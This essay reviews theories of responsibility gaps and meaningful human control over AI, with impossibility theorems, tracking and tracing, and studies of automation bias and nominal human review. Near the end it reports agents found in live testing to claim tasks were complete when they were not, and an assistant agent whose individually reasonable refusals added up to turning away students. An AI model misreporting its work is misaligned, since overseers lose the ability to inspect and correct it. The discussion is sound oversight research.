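In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in government as the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software and added three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as nobody's fault, they blame the computer, and companies own software while refusing liability for it. A loan officer could give the shopkeeper all four excuses: another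 company built the model, the refusal was probably a glitch, the computer makes the decisions, and the licence excludes all claims.

In Matthias's cases nobody knew enough. In a problem of many hands, the people involved may together know a lot, but each controls only a small part. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a partly automated car. One company makes the car, another its digital systems and a third the machine learning, which draws on data from other drivers. Separate public agencies set the technical standards, regulate the traffic and license the drivers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that bureaucracies and corporations produced gaps in culpability long before machines could learn, and that AI adds opacity to this old problem.

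*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows how a responsibility gap can arise even when everyone knows the facts. Two factories each dump 20 kg of a pollutant into a river at the same time, and 15 kg is enough to kill all the fish. Neither could have saved the fish by holding back, because the other's 20 kg would have killed them anyway. If people are responsible only for harms they could have prevented whatever others did, neither factory is responsible.

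Now suppose factory B decides after factory A and knows what A did. If A dumps, nobody is responsible in this sense, since A could not have been sure B would hold back, and B can no longer save the fish. But if A had held back, B would have been able to save them, and would have been responsible if it did not. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. They prove that when any number of agents each choose once, in a known order, someone is always responsible at some level, provided that some combination of choices would have avoided the harm.

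A bank is in factory A's position if it installs loan software in a way that leaves no officer able to stop a wrongful refusal. It may not have carelessly caused any particular refusal, but it created a situation in which nobody would be responsible. The proof does not apply directly to companies, since they act repeatedly, often at the same time and without knowing what others have done. The definition of responsibility is also very lenient, since most people would blame both factories for dumping poison in a river.

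### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove that above a certain level of AI autonomy, no way of assigning responsibility to individuals can satisfy four modest conditions. They represent humans and AI agents as a network, with an arrow wherever one participant's output influences another. For each type of outcome *o*, participant *i* receives a share of responsibility ρᵢ(*o*) between 0 and 1. The four axioms are:

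1. *Attributability.* Only participants who affected the outcome can have a share. If ρᵢ(*o*) > 0, then CEᵢ(*o*) > 0, where CEᵢ(*o*) is how much *i*'s action changed the probability of the outcome.
2. *Foreseeability bound.* No share can exceed what the participant could foresee. ρᵢ(*o*) ≤ κᵢ(*o*), where κᵢ(*o*) is the probability of the outcome given what *i* did and knew at the time.
3. *Non-vacuity.* Someone must have a share that matters. For at least one participant, ρᵢ(*o*) ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed minimum above zero.
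4. *Completeness.* The shares must account for all the responsibility. Σᵢ ρᵢ(*o*) = 1.

The theorem applies only if the network contains a feedback loop with at least one human and one AI agent. For example, a loan officer's corrections might change how an agent scores later applications, and those scores might change what the officer does. If the officer only reads the scores and nothing flows back to the agent, there is no loop. *C*_min is the smallest such loop in the network, and |*C*_min| is the number of humans and AI agents in it.

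Tibebu and Shemtaga score an agent on how far it acts outside human approval and how far it forms its beliefs independently of its supervisor, then multiply the two scores to get its autonomy. Scores of 0.8 and 0.75, for example, give an autonomy of 0.6. Λ is the lowest autonomy among the AI agents in these mixed loops.

They argue that for certain outcomes, nobody in the loop can have foresight greater than 1 − Λ. By axiom 2, nobody's share can then exceed 1 − Λ, so the shares in the smallest loop add up to at most |*C*_min| × (1 − Λ). Axiom 4 requires them to add up to 1. This is impossible when

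Λ > 1 − 1/|*C*_min|.

The threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for a loop of two and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for a loop of four. An agent with an autonomy of 0.6 is above the threshold in a loop of two. Each participant can have a share of at most 0.4, so the shares total at most 0.8 and at least 0.2 belongs to nobody. In a loop of four, the same agent causes no conflict, because the shares could total up to 1.6. The proof does not use Axiom 3.

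Tibebu and Shemtaga also describe an imaginary trading system whose smallest loop has three participants and whose autonomy is 0.621, just under the threshold of about 0.667. Raising its autonomy to 0.7 would leave a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. They ran the formula on 3,000 randomly generated networks. They acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency but does not show that it fits any real system.

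The impossibility is largely built into the axioms. If two shares are each capped below a half, they cannot add up to one, whatever they represent. The same conflict arises without any AI or feedback loop. Suppose a drunk driver knows that driving home has a 1% chance of killing someone, and then kills a pedestrian on the way. Nobody else contributed to the death. Axiom 2 limits the driver's share to 0.01, but axiom 4 requires it to be 1. This example also contradicts Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that responsibility can always be fully assigned in networks without mixed loops.

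It is a mistake to treat the probability of a harm as a ceiling on responsibility for it, because foreseeability usually works more like a threshold. Once the risk is serious enough that a drunk driver ought to stay at home, the driver can be wholly responsible for a death that results. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite a legal theory on which liability should be proportional to the probability that the defendant's act caused the harm. For the drunk driver, that probability is 1. The theory concerns doubt about what caused a past harm, not the axiom's doubt about whether a harm will happen.

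The claim that nobody's foresight can exceed 1 − Λ is also doubtful. The welfare agency may have no idea how its agent will treat a particular file but know from its records that the agent wrongly closes 30 claims in every 100. If the agent is fully autonomous, Λ is 1 and the theorem puts everyone's foresight at zero, even though the agency can foresee a wrongful closure with a probability of 0.3. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes this base rate, but the final bound leaves it out without explanation. Matthias dismissed the same kind of knowledge in his footnote about the lifts.

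The theorem also leaves out the people most likely to be responsible. It concerns outcomes that, by definition, only participants in the loop can affect. Axiom 1 therefore gives no share to the managers who bought the agent, connected it to the claims system and decided how many claims it could close. The AI agents in the loop can receive shares, although they cannot answer for anything. If only humans counted, some responsibility would go unassigned in a loop with one human at any level of autonomy above zero.

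Joint liability shows that axiom 2 is the one to give up. Under joint liability, a court can hold each of several people liable for the whole of a harm they caused together. Suppose two loan officers caused a harm that each could foresee with a probability of 0.4. Each would have a share of 1, which exceeds the ceiling of 0.4 set by axiom 2. The shares would add up to 2, which breaks the letter of axiom 4 but achieves its purpose of leaving no responsibility unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite joint liability in support of axiom 4.

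They suggest giving responsibility to groups instead of individuals, and note that the impossibility disappears if axiom 1 requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. Doing so may be worthwhile for other reasons, but the theorem does not make it necessary. The theorem shows that when responsibility is divided among people and each person's share is limited by that person's foresight, some responsibility will sometimes be left unassigned.

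### A dictator or a divided responsibility

Jiang and Naumov describe an impossibility result by Braham and van Hees (2018) about groups that vote separately on several criteria. The result doesn't depend on AI or on limits on foresight. Suppose three managers at the bank must decide whether an AI agent is safe, lawful and accurate enough to use, and each thinks it fails on a different criterion.

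| | Safe? | Lawful? | Accurate? | Use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second manager | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third manager | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each criterion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent passes every vote, so the bank uses it, even though all three managers thought the bank should not. If the agent then harms someone, each manager can truthfully say they were against using it.

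In such a setting it is almost impossible for one member to guarantee that the group avoids a bad outcome. Braham and van Hees therefore ask whether a member failed to take the action that would have been most effective in preventing it. They prove that any procedure of this kind without responsibility gaps or fragmented responsibility must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the group's decision. Responsibility is fragmented, roughly, when different members are responsible for different parts of the outcome and nobody is responsible for all of it.

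This result is more useful than Tibebu and Shemtaga's because it does not depend on one implausible axiom. It leaves a choice between gaps, fragmentation and a single decision-maker. Having a single decision-maker is less alarming than the word "dictator" suggests. For example, a bank can give its head of credit sole authority to approve the agent or switch it off, and still consult everyone else.

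Fragmentation may also be acceptable. Leo XIV asks for something close to it in n. 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he calls for responsibility to be defined at every stage. The shopkeeper could accept it if the bank had to say who was responsible for which part, but not if finding out meant phoning five companies.

### What practitioners say

Nguyen and colleagues, who found 17 conditions for unaccountability in the OpenClaw agent, also analysed interviews with 27 AI professionals: 13 with technical backgrounds, seven legal experts, and seven who worked on AI's place in society. Some of them described Matthias's problem from experience. An AI engineer said that in ordinary software one can trace a fault to a particular line of code, but that with probabilistic systems "it is difficult to point the finger at someone". A researcher asked whether developers are still accountable for a model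 that has spent six months learning on its own from new data. A computer science professor was less troubled, saying that "if a dog bites you, you are not going to sue the dog" but its owner.

But the interviewees talked more about organisations than about unpredictable machines. Of the 248 passages that Nguyen and colleagues coded, 47 concerned responsibility spread across people and companies, 38 concerned unclear or conflicting rules, and 26 concerned systems that nobody could understand or trace. Another 20 concerned practitioners who did not know the existing standards or had no contact with them, a problem absent from the 15 academic papers the researchers reviewed. These figures show what people talked about, not how common each problem is, and the interviews came from a broader project on AI accountability. Even so, they suggest that practitioners often face the problem of many hands,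 and that many do not know what is expected of them.

Several interviewees thought confusion about who is responsible suits some companies. One machine learning engineer compared AI developers to an aircraft maker blaming a supplier, and imagined a developer saying, "I am just using someone else's component." A researcher who works on auditing said start-ups do not really care about accountability because they know people mostly watch the large companies. If they are right, some responsibility gaps persist because closing them would cost companies money.

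Nguyen and colleagues think a company can often fix its internal confusion by deciding clearly who is responsible for what. Closing other gaps would take new rules or different incentives, which the companies that benefit from the present arrangements are likely to resist. Where accountability would require an AI system to feel remorse, the researchers see two options: make humans liable whether or not they were at fault, or restrict the use of the system.

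## What makes human control meaningful

Most responsibility gaps arise because nobody had enough control over what a system did. Designers could prevent many of them by building systems that always leave someone with enough control, but they would need to know what kind of control is sufficient. This kind is usually called "meaningful human control".

*Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that began publishing papers on autonomous weapons in 2013. Article 36 wanted international law to require such control over each individual attack. Governments were more receptive to the phrase than to calls for a ban because it left room for some autonomy in weapons, made sense to people without technical training, and did not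 depend on an agreed definition of "autonomy".

The word "meaningful" is needed because some human control is worthless. In a 2016 paper, Roff and Moyes gave the example of a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness". This person controls the launch in the sense that no missile is fired without them. But they know nothing about the target and would press the button whether it was a tank or a school.

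### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, turned the phrase into a philosophical theory. They built on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 argument that people must have *guidance control* over their actions to be responsible for them. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons, so that a person with a strong reason to act differently would recognise it and, in a wide enough range of circumstances, act on it. The process must also be the person's own, meaning they see that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for it.

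An agoraphobic who sees someone injured in the street may know that they ought to help and still be unable to go outside. Their behaviour does not respond to the reason they recognise. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons quite flexibly, but the process behind their decisions belongs to whoever brainwashed them. But a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because they chose that method knowing it was random.

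When a person decides by flipping a coin, the coin is part of how they decide, even though it is outside their head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat AI systems in the same way. When a bank uses a model to decide on loans, the model, the officers and the bank's rules all contribute to a refusal, so together they make up the "system" that someone has to control. The two philosophers adapt responsiveness to reasons into a condition they call tracking, and ownership into one they call tracing.

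### Tracking

A system tracks human reasons if it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that people know something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. For the bank's model, tracking requires two things to be true:

1. When the relevant human reasons favour refusing a loan, the system refuses it.
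2. Had those reasons not favoured refusing it, the system would not have refused it.

Suppose the bank refuses people because they cannot repay, and the model refuses the shopkeeper, who cannot. The refusal is correct, but it does not show that the model tracks the bank's reason. If the model would also have refused a solvent applicant from the same street, it was tracking the postcode. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It did well until it was given a photograph of a husky in the snow, which it classified as a wolf.

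The system has to respond to changes in the facts and in what people want from it. If the shopkeeper's income rises, the score should change. If the bank decides to stop penalising gaps in employment caused by illness, the model should stop penalising them too. Tracking need not be perfect, so probabilistic systems can qualify, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be for the purpose.

People can also improve tracking without improving the machine. A self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may still be under control if the city gives such cars a separate lane. A welfare agency whose AI agent cannot judge hardship could send it only claims where hardship is not a factor.

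### Tracing

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the earlier choice to drink before driving. Similarly, responsibility for a loan refusal can trace back to a manager who approved the model months before.

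The same person has to understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody is likely to stop the weapon from being used where it will fail. Making another person formally responsible would not help unless that person also understood the weapon's limits.

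Tracing can also lead back to operators who had no time to act. Van den Hoven discusses pilots who normally have to trust their aircraft's collision avoidance system because an emergency leaves only seconds. Before the flight, a pilot should check, or have others check, whether the system will allow the pilot to do what they ought to do. If the pilot could have checked and did not, responsibility for a crash can trace back to that omission. Designers should not make such checks impossible or unreasonably difficult.

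### Near and distant reasons

A person may have several reasons for the same action. For example, a driver may steer right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work tomorrow. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) places such reasons on a scale from near to distant. Near reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are simple and close in time to what the system does. Distant reasons include plans, such as arriving home safely, and the laws and values that limit those plans.

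A system can track the near reasons and miss the distant ones. In 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove into a lorry that was crossing the road, and the car's driver died. The car tracked the near reasons, since it would have slowed or turned if the driver had braked or steered. But it failed to track the driver's more distant reason, which was to arrive alive. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it did not detect that the driver, who had not touched the controls for a long time, was not ready to take over. A better design might have slowed the car and stopped it in the emergency lane once the driver ignored its warnings.

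Tesla's defence was that the driver should have been watching the road. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that it was also doubtful whether the tracing condition was met, because the driver may not have known the limits of the car or of their own ability to retake control. The name "Autopilot" probably made such a misunderstanding more likely.

AI agents can fail in a similar way without any single action going wrong. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that handles a research group leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students asking for supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The group leader cares a great deal about mentoring students and would never have approved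 this pattern, but reviewing the refusals one at a time would probably not reveal it.

### Four test cases

The loan officer who has ten seconds per file hardly affects the outcome through their own reasons, and does not understand the model well enough to satisfy tracing. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require a system to track the operator's reasons if it tracks those of other relevant people, such as designers, managers or lawmakers. If the head of credit understands the model, accepts responsibility for it and has made sure that it follows a lending policy the bank can defend, the refusals are under meaningful human control even without the officer. Having the officer there could weaken that control. The head of credit may become less careful because officers are checking the refusals, while the officers assume that somebody has tested the model. Then nobody satisfies tracing,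 although the bank appears to have added a safeguard.

Suppose the head of credit wants to keep out applicants from poor districts and commissions a model to do it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. This is the right result, because people should not escape blame for a bad plan just because their machine carried it out as intended. It also means that human control alone will not protect the shopkeeper from people who want to discriminate.

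In the third case, a welfare agency buys a model that decides claims just as its fairest caseworkers would, but nobody knows what the model can do or where it might fail. This satisfies the tracking condition but not the tracing condition. Even if the model always decides well, someone needs to understand it, because the agency otherwise has no way of knowing that it does. The agency has only good test results, which the wolf classifier also had. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that people be able to demonstrate and verify a system's responsiveness to reasons.

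It is harder to say how much the agency's staff need to understand. Tracing concerns what a system can do and what effects it may have, so a neural network could meet this condition even if nobody can interpret its connection strengths. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the theory leaves open, by design, whether it is enough to know how a system usually behaves. One of Kozlovski's examples suggests that it is not enough. Herbert, a hiring executive, rejects an applicant on the recommendation of accredited software that he has good reason to think is fair. The software is in fact biased against Black women. Herbert may know how it usually behaves and still not see that he is discriminating. The person who satisfies tracing should therefore also know whom the system is likely to fail, or at least have had it tested for that.

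Finally, an officer might know from studying the model that it misjudges seasonal businesses, and see it refuse the shopkeeper for this reason, but have no authority to overrule it. Read literally, the 2018 definition of tracing covers this officer, who understands the system and expects the shopkeeper's anger. But it would be unfair to make the officer answer for the refusal. The definition doesn't require that a person be able to act on what they understand.

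Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly repair this elsewhere in the paper by saying that tracing requires people who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. Liu and Xu (2025) say more directly in *Human-controllable AI* that a design that stops human decisions from taking effect undermines the core of meaningful human control. If tracing requires power as well as understanding, responsibility passes from the officer to whoever decided that officers could not overrule the model. The officer's remaining duty is to report the fault to someone who can fix it.

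### Whose reasons count

The bank's shareholders want profit, the regulator wants fair lending and the shopkeeper wants a loan. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that their definition does not specify whose reasons the model should track, except that the reasons must be human. People who apply the theory must decide which reasons are relevant, and they may disagree. For a self-driving car, the two philosophers would put the traffic rules above a driver's personal interpretation of them.

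Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that the word "reason" is ambiguous. A motivating reason is whatever moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the action. Someone who takes an umbrella because they wrongly expect rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp thinks tracking must concern normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory does. Drug addicts, for example, act on their own desires but lack the ability to respond to the good reasons for stopping.

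On this reading, the model built to exclude poor districts fails tracking, because prejudice is not a good reason to refuse a loan. This failure does not excuse the head of credit, even if it means the model was not under meaningful human control, because guidance control requires only the capacity to respond to good reasons. The head of credit could have recognised that the plan was wrong and commissioned a different model, so the process as a whole had that capacity, and the head of credit failed to use it.

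Veluwenkamp also sees a problem with using tracking to decide who is responsible:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. Tracking is supposed to help with this, because the people whose reasons the system tracks are the ones in control.
3. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every normative reason is *agent-neutral*, meaning that it is a reason for everyone alike.
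4. If so, no set of reasons belongs to one person more than to another, and tracking cannot identify who is responsible.

A car's designer and its driver have the same reason to avoid hurting a pedestrian. A car that automatically brakes for the pedestrian tracks the reasons of both, so tracking alone doesn't settle which of them controls it.

Defenders of the theory could deny that all reasons are agent-neutral, but many people accept moral theories on which they are. They could instead return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Veluwenkamp prefers to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible and to treat tracking as a requirement on how the system behaves. Baum and colleagues reply that reasons belong to people through their roles. For example, the leader of a research group, unlike a stranger,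 has a duty to supervise the group's students. Baum and colleagues accept that this answer works only where there is a principal whose role supplies the reasons.

Their reply suits a personal assistant better than a bank, where dozens of people in different roles share the duty to lend fairly. Veluwenkamp's solution seems better for organisations. To find out who should answer for refusing the shopkeeper a loan, it helps more to ask who understood the model and could have changed it than whose reasons it served.

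Even if everyone agrees whose reasons count, those reasons may not favour one choice over the others. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and argues that it causes problems for both tracking and tracing. Suppose an agency has one training grant left and two applicants, one who needs it more and one who would probably do more with it. If the agency's reasons support both choices, a system could give the grant to either applicant without ignoring those reasons. But a system that always puts need first applies a policy that nobody at the agency chose. The agency's managers could explain why the decision was acceptable, but not why one applicant got the grant over the other.

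### Whether the term is too vague

Kozlovski cites Davidovic and Robbins, among others, to show that the concept of meaningful human control has remained vague and contested in law. Liu and Xu, also citing Robbins, say it has no universally accepted definition and think its unclear meaning hinders its direct use in policy or legislation. Even Abbink and colleagues, who include Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, write that the term's precise meaning "remains an open question". If a law required only "meaningful human control" over loan refusals, a bank's lawyer could not tell from it whether ten seconds of review per file was enough.

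Defenders reply that the standard has to vary with the setting. A self-driving car must obey traffic rules but need not follow the laws of war, and a care robot should be more sensitive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which adapts tracking and tracing to scientific research, uses the standards of each discipline to determine what counts as understanding. Banks could similarly use the standards that credit risk specialists already apply to their models.

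This is a reasonable defence of a general principle. Courts have long worked with "reasonable care", which is also vague, but they have had many cases in which to settle what it requires. Meaningful human control has no comparable body of decisions, so a regulator who puts it into a rule should also specify how much time, knowledge and authority a reviewer needs. Specifying this is more important if, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio propose, systems can meet the tracking and tracing criteria to different degrees, because without a minimum almost any company could truthfully claim to have some meaningful human control.

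### Turning the conditions into design requirements

Researchers have recently tried to make the theory usable by engineers. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews its use in defence, driving and health care and proposes principles and a framework for any autonomous system. The framework divides a system into parts and considers the people who influence each part, from operators to regulators. This corrects a weakness Calvert finds in an earlier framework for weapons, in which the operator was the only human. Maintaining human control is still a small problem in robotic surgery, because most surgical robots directly follow the surgeon's commands.

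Work on automated driving has gone furthest in measuring meaningful human control. Calvert describes a method for scoring how far each person connected with a car can exert meaningful control over it. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Delft, continues this line of research. Scores can help engineers compare designs, but they do not establish what score a regulator should require.

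Baum and colleagues set three requirements for AI agents, as part of a proposal for overseeing agents by setting their limits in advance:

- *Articulability.* People must be able to give the agent reasons that allow for exceptions, as well as fixed rules. The group leader might want it to decline unexpected requests from journalists, but not one from an old collaborator who is writing for a newspaper.
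- *Inspectability.* People must be able to compare the agent's behaviour over time with those reasons, in a form they can actually read. A million machine-readable justifications would not be enough.
- *Modifiability.* Corrections must reach the agent reliably and in good time, without retraining it from scratch. Once the group leader notices what is happening to the students, the agent should treat next week's requests differently.

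These requirements are more useful to an engineer than the original conditions because they are testable. The group leader could test tracking directly by changing an instruction and checking whether the agent's decisions change.

Current agents may not meet these requirements. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and others that found eleven kinds of failure in agents under live testing, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. The group leader could not rely on such an agent's reports to inspect it and would need records that the agent does not write. If a high-risk agent cannot meet the requirements, Baum and colleagues would postpone its use rather than relax them.

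## How well human reviewers perform, and who gets blamed

A reviewer can have the time, knowledge and authority to overrule a machine and still not notice that it is wrong. Long before banks used AI to assess loans, researchers began measuring how often reviewers notice such errors.

### Automation bias and Green's review

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when available evidence contradicts it. A loan officer makes an error of commission by signing a refusal because the model recommends it, although the payslips in the file show the applicant can repay. The officer makes an error of omission by accepting an obviously forged payslip because the software raised no alert.

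Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, including laws, bills and guidance documents, and compared what they require of people with research on what people can do. Green uses "oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular result, as when a judge decides whether to follow a program's advice to release a defendant before trial.

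Some of these policies restrict decisions made "solely" by software. An agency can comply with the letter of such a rule by having an official sign whatever the software recommends. Other policies leave the final decision to the official's discretion, but people tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the algorithm and weighs all the relevant information. But studies have found that explanations can make people trust a recommendation more even when it is wrong, and that automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check.

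Green gives examples of people trusting software too much and too little. Police officers in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants, and they were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Green counts the judges' overrides as harmful, which is partly an opinion about how many people should be in jail before trial. The racial difference is harder to defend, unless the judges knew relevant facts that the score left out.

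Some of the evidence was more encouraging. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors by a program that scored families' risk. Algorithmic advice can also make people's predictions more accurate overall, even though they are bad at choosing when to depart from it. The review therefore shows that nobody should assume human oversight works without testing it, not that oversight is always useless. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions.

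### Hiring, lending, medicine and AI agents

More recent experiments have tested whether reviewers notice discrimination. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The candidates were all men with similar qualifications, and their names and club memberships indicated whether they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants worked without AI in one round and with unbiased recommendations from a simulated AI in another. In two more rounds, the AI favoured candidates of one race, moderately in one round and completely in the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on how often real language models had preferred white candidates.

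Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no difference, and even people who thought the recommendations were poor were sometimes influenced by them. Taking a test beforehand of how readily they associated race with social status helped a little, making participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

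Because the candidates were equally qualified, participants lost nothing by following the AI in any single round. This makes their deference easier to understand, and it also makes the experiment realistic. A recruiter can have a good reason for each choice and still discriminate over a year, much as the research group leader's agent did when it turned away students.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, ran a larger experiment for the European Commission with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first asked about 500 other people to add up numbers and to play a game that measured whether they repaid money. The professionals then chose which of these people to hire for the adding task or lend to in the game. Some chose without advice, while others had advice from an AI trained only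 for accuracy, which favoured men and Germans, or from one trained to be fair about gender and nationality.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The discriminatory AI swayed their choices against women and Italians, and having a human make the final decision did not prevent this. The fair AI made their choices less biased by gender, but their own preferences still affected whom they picked. Their advisers also barely improved their results:

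| Task and type of AI | Professionals without AI | Professionals with AI advice | Following the AI every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, accuracy-trained | 109.1 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, accuracy-trained | 59.1 | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The lending figures are the average number of points repaid on a loan of 100, and the hiring figures are the average number of sums the chosen person solved. Without advice, the professionals did no better than random choice. When they had advice, they rejected so many good recommendations that they lost almost all the benefit of the advice, and they still accepted enough biased ones to discriminate.

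The comparison is a little unfair to the professionals, because the AI had learned from data on these tasks, while a banker has no experience predicting who will repay in a laboratory game. A real credit officer might do better. But this disadvantage would not explain why the professionals followed the fair and discriminatory systems equally often.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 82% to 46%.

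There is less evidence on how well people review the actions of AI agents. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Measuring how well they review requests would require knowing what share of the harmful ones they refuse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to switch from approving each step to watching for trouble. This may be a better use of their attention, but the figures don't show whether they catch more errors.

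### Cigna's 1.2-second denials

In all these experiments, people could look at the case before deciding. Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, apparently made decisions without looking at the cases.

ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software checked whether each treatment matched an approved diagnosis. If it did not, a doctor signed the denial, usually in a batch and without opening the patient's file. According to a doctor who had left the company, signing off a batch of 50 took only ten seconds.

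One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. Spending five minutes on each would have taken about 10,000 hours, or roughly five years of full-time work. Even a conscientious doctor could not have reviewed them properly in two months.

The system saved money because a proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the treatments. Cigna had paid every claim for one nerve test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the system would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although the test was meant to detect a deficiency. Seven months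 after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been necessary.

Cigna called the article "riddled with factual errors". It said that the system covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, reviews claims after treatment and automatically pays 94% of them. It also said that most patients owe nothing extra after a denial and that their doctors can resubmit the claim with a different diagnosis code. According to the company, the software only matches codes, without algorithms or AI, and doctors have no incentive to deny claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna also called the article "misleading and inflammatory" in court.

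Cigna's reply matters for how much harm the denials did, since wrongly refusing a blood test is less serious than wrongly refusing an operation. But the 94% figure does not show how many denials were mistakes. Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but would not explain how they examined them. Whether the software counts as AI matters little. If it settles a claim by matching codes, the doctor contributes only a signature. The oversight is then nominal, because the patient receives a letter signed by a doctor who, on ProPublica's account, knew nothing about the patient.

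### Why reviewers miss errors

The Cigna doctors had too little time to review properly, but time alone is not enough. Participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues had four minutes for five résumés and still followed biased recommendations.

Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. A study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, doctors found them in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. The researchers compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the decline. But if it reflects lost skill, these doctors would also be worse at noticing what the AI missed.

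People also pay less attention when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

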